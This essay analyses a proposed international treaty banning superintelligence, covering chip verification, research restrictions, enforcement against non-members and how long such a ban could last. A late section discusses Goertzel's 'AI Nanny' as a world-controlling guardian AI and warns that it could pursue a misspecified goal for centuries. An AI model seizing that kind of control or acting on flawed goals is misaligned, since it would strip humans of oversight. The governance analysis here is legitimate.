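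Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concludes that many of the ideal verification tools don't exist yet but that physical access can often make up for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a framework from the IAEA, splits verification into smaller goals and looks for weaknesses in each proposed check. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable approaches but predicts severe political trouble over detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons.

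Bourgon said on Clearer Thinking that physical inspectors and monitoring equipment in data centers could stop a good deal of training now if the American and Chinese leaders wanted it. These crude checks would also disrupt a lot of harmless computing, because they can't distinguish finely between permitted and forbidden work. Chips that reported their own activity would be much less disruptive. Bourgon thought existing chips could already do most of the reporting, and that the hard part was making chips their owners couldn't tamper with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust controls would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress in the year after the estimate appeared.

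Some of the gaps are narrowing. Rerunning a sample of work is a good check only if honest work gives the same answer each time, and AI chips often seem to give slightly different answers. A June 2026 MIRI paper reports that these differences come from rounding, and that software can predict and reproduce them exactly. MIRI also published studies of how to detect training from the signals chips give off, and of whether training spread over many sites would undermine controls on computing. In 2025 Scher treated the question about spread-out training as important and open, because the plan to slow the connections between chips works less well if training needs less communication.

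### Restricting research

Limits on chips alone would fail because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of threefold a year. If the computation needed kept falling that fast, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would drop below the threshold for monitoring in a little over four years. A later MIRI analysis suggests the rate could be 60-fold a year for developers catching up with the leaders.

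The treaty therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and work on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal.

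The ban on research is the hardest part to enforce, because research may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could keep in touch with a group that size, interview its members and check where they were working. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

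The treaty would rely partly on making permitted work attractive. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of an international center, set up in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. They also discuss much harsher measures, suggesting in a footnote that governments explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

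The ban would severely restrict free inquiry, because members couldn't allow anyone to publish prohibited research or teach it, even in a university lecture. In the United States, a law like this would probably be challenged in court. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the secrecy law was constitutional. AI researchers could ask the technical body to change which work is prohibited, but the draft describes no independent court to hear an appeal.

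Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary. Given their premises, they are probably right, because if methods improved freely, inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips. The restriction would also be hard to keep narrow, since a technique that reveals how a model reaches its answers might help researchers make the model safer but also more capable.

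Bourgon thinks a taboo could help enforce a ban. He told Clearer Thinking that tens of thousands of people have the skills to edit the genes of human embryos, yet hardly any do, because other scientists would ostracize them. He Jiankui edited embryos despite that taboo. For now, a researcher who ignored an AI taboo would still need many chips to build anything dangerous, and inspectors would be monitoring those chips. The worst case is a new method that needs few chips, because the research ban would then be nearly the only safeguard left.

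### Spies, informants and inspections on demand

The technical body would rely heavily on what governments found out for themselves. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide forbidden work from them, and they could pass on any intelligence they gathered. The United States and China would each run an independent check, using everything the body collected.

Informants would get unusually strong protection. Any contract that forbade reporting a violation would be void, and member countries would offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear inspection system has nothing like this. Such protection could matter a great deal, since good evidence of the Soviet germ weapons program came only when a laboratory director defected. A secret AI project would also employ many people, some of whom might be afraid of what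 they were building.

Members could also request a surprise inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the request needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, and when the council consists of the United States and China, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The treaty borrows surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would remove the veto, if the two governments accepted it.

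### Countries outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. A worldwide ban therefore needs a way to deal with countries that don't join.

The ban would encourage countries to join by letting members own AI chips under supervision and barring outsiders from buying chips or the machines to make them. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members would normally impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data center. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and it couldn't use the operation to take territory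 or change the country's government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

Precedents for enforcing a ban by force include Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. The United States also bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An air strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent, and a treaty's provisions on self-defense wouldn't bind a government that hadn't signed it.

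### Would the major powers refuse or cheat?

Many people doubt that the major powers would ever accept these terms. President Trump wants to encourage superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Far more money is also at stake than in earlier bans. Scher put the market for CFCs around the time of the Montreal Protocol at roughly $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Annual sales and share prices aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still very large. MIRI has compiled statements from as early as 2017 in which Chinese officials and public figures show a willingness to engage on global AI governance. These are some reason to open talks, though a government can favor global governance without wanting to halt its own companies.

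A government that signed might also cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Its leaders might do so because they suspected a rival of cheating, or because they hoped to gain an advantage by cheating alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this misjudges what leaders would want if they understood the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they argue that leaders who expected a superintelligence to kill its own makers would comply and help catch anyone who cheated. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die.

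The reply works only for leaders who are nearly certain of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a reckless government might take the risk if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone would die. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments agree to a ban. It might be, but a leader who thought a superintelligence had a 90 percent chance of obeying its maker could sign sincerely and still worry that a rival was building one in secret. He might then start a secret project of his own as insurance, which he would have no reason to do if he thought control was impossible.

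Inspections can help with this because they lower the chance that a rival is cheating unseen, but they don't change anyone's mind about superintelligence itself. On Clearer Thinking, Bourgon suggested that China and the United States start with a smaller agreement, such as limits on publishing the weights of models with dangerous abilities. Each side could easily check whether the other's companies were complying. Such an agreement wouldn't prevent superintelligence, but it would get the two governments used to making rules together before they had to make harder ones.

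### A temporary design for a permanent ban

The draft treaty is "of unlimited duration" and its articles give no condition for lifting the ban, so read alone, the ban is close to permanent. In the explanation published with it, however, Scher and colleagues write that restrictions might end once researchers had been solving safety problems for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed with care. Their plan ends with the safe creation of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think a delay of eighty years "might well be enough".

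If governments kept the treaty but gave up on that last stage, much of the enforcement system could continue unchanged. The IAEA has existed since 1957, and its inspectors can work without an end date. A chip register, factory inspections, protection for informants and export controls could also run indefinitely, as long as countries kept paying for them.

Keeping existing chips is harder to justify under a permanent ban than under a temporary one. A country that suddenly broke the treaty could use the chips it already had, leaving others little time to react. Scher and colleagues note that if everyone scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against this because people would lose the useful things that current AI does. That choice is reasonable for a few decades, but over centuries there would be many more opportunities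 for a sudden breach, so a government that never meant to build superintelligence would have a stronger case for scrapping the hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists dismantling the chip supply chain among the options for a long moratorium.

The research rules would change even more. A permanent ban would not need the safety research whose success is meant to end a temporary one. Governments would also have to restrict research on AI chips forever, which could eventually hold back computing in general. But some of the policing would get easier. If nobody expected the ban to end, countries would have less reason to keep laboratories and trained staff ready to restart.

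A permanent ban would also need different political rules. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, so two governments could end a ban that the rest of the world wanted to keep. Requiring more countries to agree would make the ban harder to lift, but also harder to tighten if a new training method needed far less computation. A council designed around the two strongest AI powers of 2025 might also be badly out of date by 2125. The permanent seats on the UN Security Council still reflect who won the Second World War.

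The draft also lets a country withdraw on a year's notice if it gives up its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines, or disables them under supervision. Barnett and Scher ask how a halt could survive changes of government, and say it would have to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 after one change of president.

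## How long could such a ban last?

A permanent ban would have to survive every election, coup and war for as long as anyone could build superintelligence. How long it is likely to last depends on its failure rate, which is the chance that it breaks down in a given year if it has held until then.

If a ban has the same chance h of failing each year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)^T, because it must survive every one of those years. When h is small, this is almost exactly e^(−hT).

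| Failure rate per year | Even chance of having failed by | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Year 69 | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | Practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | Year 693 | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About year 6,900 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About year 69,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A ban with a 99 percent chance of surviving any given year would probably fail within a lifetime. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a ban could have no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year.

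On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called H.F. asked why people couldn't accept a future of more than about 10,000 years in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species and never build general AI. A ban would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per year to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. In January 2024, after discussing the post with others, H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

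### One success is enough

A single successful breakout, in any year, would defeat the ban. If the 193 members of the United Nations were equally likely to break out and acted independently, each country's chance of doing so in a given year would have to be about 1 in 2 million to keep the overall chance of failure at 1 in 10,000.

If somebody started a serious secret project once a decade, inspectors would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 to reach the same overall rate. Earlier inspectors and intelligence agencies did far worse, including with Soviet germ weapons.

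A ban could also fail without anyone cheating. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might not last as long as it needs to. Even if no secret project existed, leaders might fear one so much that they considered cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

On the other hand, a treaty can lapse without anybody building a superintelligence, which is the disaster that supporters of a ban fear. Since 690, Japanese priests and carpenters have rebuilt the main shrine at Ise roughly every 20 years. Civil wars stopped them for more than a century, and then they started again. Governments could likewise restore a lapsed ban, as long as nobody had built a superintelligence in the meantime. How long they had to do so would depend mostly on hardware, and they would have the most time if the world had scrapped its AI chips and chip factories.

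### Would the failure rate change over time?

A constant failure rate is a convenient assumption, and for some political institutions it may be roughly true. Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires fitted a constant rate of collapse, with an average life of about 220 years. An empire that had lasted three centuries was no safer than a new one. An institution with the same failure rate would have about a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

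A ban on superintelligence might last longer because it would change the society living under it. After a few generations, most people would never have considered building one, and a career in forbidden research would seem as strange as a career in human cloning. Companies that had expected to profit from superintelligence would have closed or moved into other business.

Expertise would fade too. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because designers rely on judgment that they learn from one another and never fully write down. If nobody trained successors, later designers would have to work much of it out again. Something similar happened on a small scale after the United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified warhead material. American engineers found that they no longer knew how to produce it reliably,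 but they recovered the process within several years once the government wanted it. Lost expertise would slow a breakout and give inspectors more time, but it would not make a breakout impossible.

A ban's age would also be evidence of how strong it was. Suppose that at the start people think the ban's chance of failing each year is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The ban would then have about a 45 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, because it would probably last that long if the lower rate were correct. A planner who instead used the average of the two rates, about half a percent, would wrongly put that chance at less than 1 percent. If the ban were still standing after 500 years, people could be 99 percent sure that the lower rate was correct.

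Other changes would raise the failure rate. If the ban covered only AI, neuroscientists might still discover how the brain learns so efficiently. Computing hardware would get cheaper unless governments also restricted chips for ordinary uses. People might also forget the reason for the ban, especially if it succeeded. The world saw what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but people four centuries into a successful ban would never have seen what a superintelligence does. They would know only very old arguments, some of which might be wrong by then.

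The number of governments that have to comply can also change. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. All three gave up the weapons within five years, but any later breakup could leave AI chips with a government that never agreed to the ban.

Settlements beyond Earth would be even harder to police. The draft treaty requires countries to open a site within 24 hours of an approved request, but a trip to Mars takes more than six months. A radio signal from the nearest other star takes over four years to reach Earth, so a colony there could finish a project before anyone here knew it had begun.

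In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI (2026) sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by whether they could reverse the loss. Governments can recover from some losses, such as a rival's refusal to allow inspections or a failure to deter violators. It would be difficult to undo the spread of hardware or a shift toward more AI-developing countries and looser alliances, and almost impossible to undo better algorithms or the existence of a dangerous model.

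Over centuries, this difference would matter a great deal, because permanent losses such as the publication of an algorithm would accumulate, while temporary ones such as a hostile president's term would end. A trained model is especially hard to get rid of. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. If a ban began after developers had trained a model that could do AI research by itself, governments would have to worry about hidden copies forever.

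### How a limit on computation wears out

The training limits in the draft treaty and the Sanders-Casar pause would weaken as better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computation.

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 operations to train today and the amount needed falls threefold every year. After ten years it will have fallen 59,049-fold (3^10), to about 1.7 × 10^20 operations. A single H100 chip, at about 10^15 operations a second, could do that in two days. The draft treaty would let anyone use almost sixty times as much without permission.

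Governments could lower the limit to keep pace, but not for long. Scher and Thiergart point out that at the threefold rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett expects control over computing to fail around the time a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

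The threefold figure comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and later estimates range from 2.1-fold to 60-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without particular innovations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Extrapolating to larger models, they could account for gains of about 2.1-fold a year, the lowest of these estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling price of running AI models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

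Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using results from 38 tests. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computation improves ability, and credited the remaining improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is that better methods have the same effect each year as a sixfold increase in computation. That figure depends heavily on which Llama generation they use, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

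The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It compares successive models that reached a given level of ability with record-low computation, and finds that the record fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are combined. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with a plausible range of twofold to 200-fold.

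The table shows how long it would take at each rate before one H100 could do today's 10^25-operation job in a month.

| Source | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until one H100 could do it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 7.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 years |
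| MIRI | 20-fold | 2.8 years |

The last column is not a forecast, because these trends can't continue for long. If the computation needed kept falling threefold a year, then after twenty years one H100 could finish the 10^25-operation job in about three seconds. A program has to at least process the examples it learns from, so there must be some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows what it is.

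The ban itself would also slow algorithmic progress, although researchers disagree about how much. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains came from a few innovations that work much better at large scale, mainly the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They estimate that switching to the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. At very small scales, all the progress they could find over about a decade cut it only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. They conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress and keep researchers from noticing which ideas are worth pursuing.

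The evidence on the other side comes from an earlier study by Barnett, who also wrote *The Closing Window*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimated how much computation it took to develop each. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

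The two findings are compatible. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments that produced the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what the draft treaty would let anyone use freely. Under a ban, somebody could invent the next transformer on a few chips but might not discover how good it was. The threshold would then lose its effectiveness more slowly, but dangerous ideas could accumulate in public, and the first group to obtain enough hardware could use them. The ban would therefore depend heavily on the draft treaty's research restrictions.

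The fastest estimates probably overstate how quickly superintelligence would become cheaper. They measure how fast developers catch up with a level others have already reached, often by training a small model on the output of a larger one. Under a ban, nobody would have built a superintelligence for others to copy.

The human brain gives a rough idea of where the minimum might lie. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating how much computation would match it. He thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough, given the right software, and many of his estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17. One H100 runs at about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years of learning at that speed adds up to about 10^24 operations, which is also the draft treaty's main limit on training.

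That comparison is loose, because evolution prepared the brain for learning over hundreds of millions of years, and an engineer starting from nothing might need far more computation. The brain also shows only that modest hardware can support human-level ability, and superintelligence might need much more. Still, the brain runs on about 20 watts, and a threshold that seems strict today could prove too lenient once researchers understand learning better. A permanent ban that depended mainly on counting operations would probably fail within decades.

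### What has lasted a thousand years?

If chip limits eventually stop working, a lasting ban would depend on people continuing to enforce it. A few institutions have lasted a very long time. The Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, dates its founding to 578 and remained independent until 2006. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognizable form, around 70 of them universities. His list was slightly generous, since it included Iceland's parliament, which did not meet between 1800 and 1845.

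These examples are less encouraging than they look, because a list of survivors leaves out the far larger number of institutions that disappeared. The survivors also had an easier task. The Catholic Church lost much of northern Europe in the Reformation but survived, and the University of Bologna is no worse off when students who dislike it go elsewhere. An agency enforcing a worldwide ban would have to keep the compliance of every country capable of building a superintelligence.

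Rules can outlast institutions. Observant Jews have avoided pork for well over 2,000 years, mostly without a state to enforce the rule. But the rule binds only people who accept it, and others can eat pork without undermining it. The taboo on incest between close relatives exists in nearly every known society and may be as old as humanity, but people break it every day. A taboo on superintelligence would have to be stronger than any on record, unless inspectors could reliably stop the people who ignored it.

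Nothing that people have organized has lasted 10,000 years. Writing is only about half that old, and farming had barely begun.

### Warning people for 10,000 years

Governments have tried to plan that far ahead for only one purpose, keeping people away from buried nuclear waste. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the United States buries waste from its weapons program in a salt bed about 650 meters beneath the New Mexico desert. The Environmental Protection Agency required planners to consider the next 10,000 years and did not let them assume that anyone would still be guarding the site after the first 100.

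That assumption casts serious doubt on whether a permanent ban could last. A ban consists almost entirely of active control, such as inspections, chip registers and police work, and the EPA told planners not to rely on active control for more than a century.

For the remaining 9,900 years, the planners turned to warnings. In 1984 the linguist Thomas Sebeok advised the American government not to count on any single message staying readable that long. He proposed that each generation rewrite the warning for the next few. He also suggested an "atomic priesthood", a small group of experts who would choose their own successors and spread rituals and legends to keep people away even after the public had forgotten why.

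In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams of experts to design markers for the site. They proposed huge earthworks and messages in several languages, with blank space for later visitors to add translations. The teams recommended many overlapping markers in case some failed, and they thought success would become less likely as the centuries passed. When the EPA certified the site in 1998, it gave the planned markers no credit in the safety calculations. A later international project, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency finished in 2019, also advised against relying on any single method and recommended combining archives, markers and local involvement, and renewing them over time.

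The task at the waste site is easier than keeping a ban on superintelligence. The markers only need to stop people who would dig without knowing about the waste, and the planners don't count it as their failure if somebody understands the warning and digs anyway. A ban has to stop people who know what they are doing. A leak would poison a limited area, so the EPA could accept a small chance of one, but a ban fails if even one project builds superintelligence.

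A warning could also work against a ban. Some people have argued for leaving nuclear waste sites unmarked, because a monument would attract treasure hunters, as the pyramids did. Few people would want the waste once they knew what it was, but many would want a superintelligence, and each warning would draw their attention to it. The leaders of Yudkowsky's dath ilan avoid this danger by keeping the reason for their ban secret. Sebeok's priesthood would work much like dath ilan's Keepers, and outsiders could not check either group.

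### Can a ban outlast the odds?

Bostrom doubted that a technological plateau could last. He argued that the human condition occupies only a narrow band of the levels of technology a civilization could reach, and that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilization is to stay within that band the whole time.

He made the argument mathematically for a civilization that keeps collapsing and recovering. Each cycle carries some chance of extinction or of a breakthrough to something radically different. Unless that chance falls toward zero quickly enough, the pattern eventually ends "with probability one". He thought plateaus were similar. A ban with a constant failure rate would also eventually end.

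A ban's yearly risk of failure might well fall over time. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and halves every 50 years. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.72 over all future time, so the chance that the ban never fails is e^(−0.72), or about 49 percent. Most of the danger comes early, with a 30 percent chance of failure in the first 50 years.

If the yearly risk of failure fell more slowly, the ban would still fail eventually. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in year 100 and falls in inverse proportion to the ban's age, so that it is half a percent in year 200 and a tenth of a percent in year 1,000. The ban keeps getting safer, but the yearly risks add up without limit. A ban that had reached year 100 would have a 10 percent chance of reaching year 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of reaching year 10,000.

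A realistic failure rate would probably fall for a few centuries and then level off. As habits form and expertise is lost, fewer people may want a superintelligence or know how to build one, but a war or revolution could still destroy the enforcement system in any century. If the annual rate started at 1 percent, halved every 50 years until it reached 1 in 10,000, and stayed there, the ban would have about a 46 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 19 percent chance of lasting 10,000. Those odds are much better than if the rate stayed at 1 percent, but they assume that cheaper hardware, better science and new states never push it back up. That assumption is optimistic on present evidence, since nobody has found a way to keep thresholds effective without restricting research indefinitely.

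To lower the rate further, people would need a political order that wars and revolutions couldn't overturn. For this reason, Bostrom thought a plateau might last longer than a cycle of collapses. He imagined a very stable government that preferred the status quo and had "greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control".

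## Does enforcing the ban itself need advanced technology?

A government that stable would need tools that don't exist yet, and many of them would probably rely on AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a permanent ban:

1. A ban that lasts for many centuries needs near-perfect detection of secret projects, and institutions that almost never fail.
2. People can't achieve either without very advanced surveillance or AI.
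3. Surveillance or AI that advanced would be the technology the ban forbids, or so close to it that somebody could easily turn one into the other.
4. So a lasting ban needs what it forbids.

The first premise is hard to deny if "permanent" is taken literally, because even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over the centuries. People who want a ban for only a few decades can accept one that is much less reliable, and the dilemma hardly affects them. The second and third premises are more doubtful.

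### Watching everyone

The best-known argument that safety may require mass surveillance is in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15 percent of humanity dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

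The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly disapprove of the act. The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

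To show why these features matter, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but the banned students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It might confiscate glass, but scattered pieces would remain. Punishment wouldn't deter people who didn't care what happened to them. The only general protection would be to catch bomb-makers while they were preparing.

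Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. He sarcastically names it a "freedom tag". Software analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. For today's population, that would be nearly $1.2 trillion a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, has a regular budget of roughly half a billion dollars.

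A ban on superintelligence wouldn't need this kind of surveillance at first. Bostrom distinguishes the easy bomb from dangers that arise because a few powerful states have strong reasons to act destructively, and in a footnote he gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible example of the second kind. Watching citizens does little about that kind of danger. Governments would have to make binding agreements with one another and keep them, which is politically hard but doesn't require citizens to wear cameras.

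The problem would change if training took so little computing power that a small group could do it on ordinary computers. In one respect this would be worse than the easy bomb, because a builder could cause a disaster without wishing anyone harm, by wrongly believing that his machine was safe. Bostrom and two colleagues have called a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step alone, somebody will probably take it even if it is very unwise, because only one person has to misjudge it.

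Even the panopticon might not need superhuman AI. Bostrom thought in 2019 that a state making full use of the technology then available could deal with a considerable share of cases like the easy bomb. Recognizing that somebody is soldering a circuit board is a much narrower skill than designing the board.

The system would need an enormous amount of computing power, though. If one H100 chip could analyze 100 video feeds at once, which is only a guess, watching eight billion people would take 80 million chips. If somebody linked them all and switched them to training, they could perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the Sanders-Casar pause begins, in about two minutes. Chips scattered across many countries with slow connections would be far less efficient. Still, a world that built this system to prevent superintelligence would have much more computing power, the main ingredient for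 creating it, than any AI company has today.

### A superhuman guard

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011), an AI researcher who wants superintelligence eventually, suggested building a weaker machine first. He thought nobody could halt technology and nobody yet knew how to build a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well. The weaker machine would protect people from their own inventions while they worked on that problem.

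His "AI Nanny" would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include helping to end disease and scarcity, preventing technologies that threatened its work, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel admitted that the 200-year figure was somewhat arbitrary.

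Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), describes a Nanny that could delay the Singularity until people understood it better. The Singularity is the moment when machines far smarter than people begin to transform the world. The article also considers a Nanny that would prevent it "eternally", which would be a permanent ban enforced by a machine.

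Goertzel called the Nanny only "mildly" superhuman, but he also suggested it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is superintelligence by any current definition, so the ban it was supposed to enforce would outlaw it. If Yampolskiy is right that people can't control a superintelligence, they can't control the Nanny either. If they can control it, the fear of losing control is a weaker reason for a ban, though people might still want one because they fear unemployment or loss of purpose.

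According to *Nanny AI*, an online encyclopedia entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thought this was plainly wrong. He argued that a machine that rewrites itself into something far smarter has to keep its goals through every rewrite. The Nanny would hardly change, and he expected it to keep its goals because nothing would push it to abandon them.

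Goertzel's reply deals with changing goals much better than with badly specified ones. A machine that pursued a slightly wrong goal for 200 years, with control of the world's robots, could do terrible damage without ever altering itself. He wanted to program the machine to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it had misunderstood its goals, but he conceded that it might misinterpret that instruction too. The risk is greater for a permanent Nanny, because nothing would ever replace it.

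### Institutions that can't drift

A lasting ban needs institutions that stay committed to it as well as ways to detect violations, and AI might help even more with that commitment than with detection. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do everything people can do might keep an institution stable for millions of years or longer.

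They argue that human institutions change because founders die and their successors want other things, officials disagree about what the founding documents mean, soldiers refuse orders, or a rival takes over. Software could avoid much of this. A digital record can last indefinitely if computers routinely compare several copies and repair any errors. AI systems trained to serve the institution's aims wouldn't grow old, and engineers could restore them from an earlier copy if they began to drift from those aims. The institution could also consult a stored system that understood the founders' intentions in detail when difficult questions arose. If these systems also ran the army and the police, rebels would find few people there to recruit.

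The claim has weak points. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in his essays on why this century might be the most important in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he described his treatment of lock-in, which relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, as "pretty hand-wavy". The later paper is much more detailed, but it assumes that engineers can make AI reliably loyal to a given set of aims, which nobody has yet shown how to do.

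If Finnveden and his co-authors are right, advanced AI is the best-understood way of making anything permanent, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would give it up. A group could use advanced AI to lock in a religion or a constitution, but it couldn't use it to lock in the absence of advanced AI unless it made an exception for itself.

The argument is that advanced AI would be enough for extreme stability. Something else might also be enough, at least for a shorter time, so this doesn't prove that a ban without AI must fail soon. Human institutions alone might keep a ban going for 1,000 years, but their odds are much worse over 10,000, and nobody has described a way to make a ban last millions of years without machines. So the second premise becomes more convincing the longer the ban has to last.

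### Fewer factories and older chips

Enforcement can start with fairly ordinary tools. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies mostly on human inspectors, and guarding a few chip factories doesn't require superhuman AI. Bostrom agrees that restricting materials is an excellent way to handle some dangers, but says it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. Chips will be in roughly that position if the computation needed to train a dangerous system keeps falling.

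Governments could counter that by holding down the general level of computing. Bostrom similarly says that uranium enrichment technology would ideally go backward, so that bomb material became harder and more expensive to make. The table applies the idea to chips, showing roughly how much hardware someone would need to perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit for training, within a year.

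| Best chips available | Operations per second, each | Number needed | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2022 | 10^15 | 32 | 22 kilowatts |
| Graphics card, about 2010 | 10^12 | 32,000 | 8 megawatts |
| Desktop computer, about 2000 | 10^9 | 32 million | 3 gigawatts |

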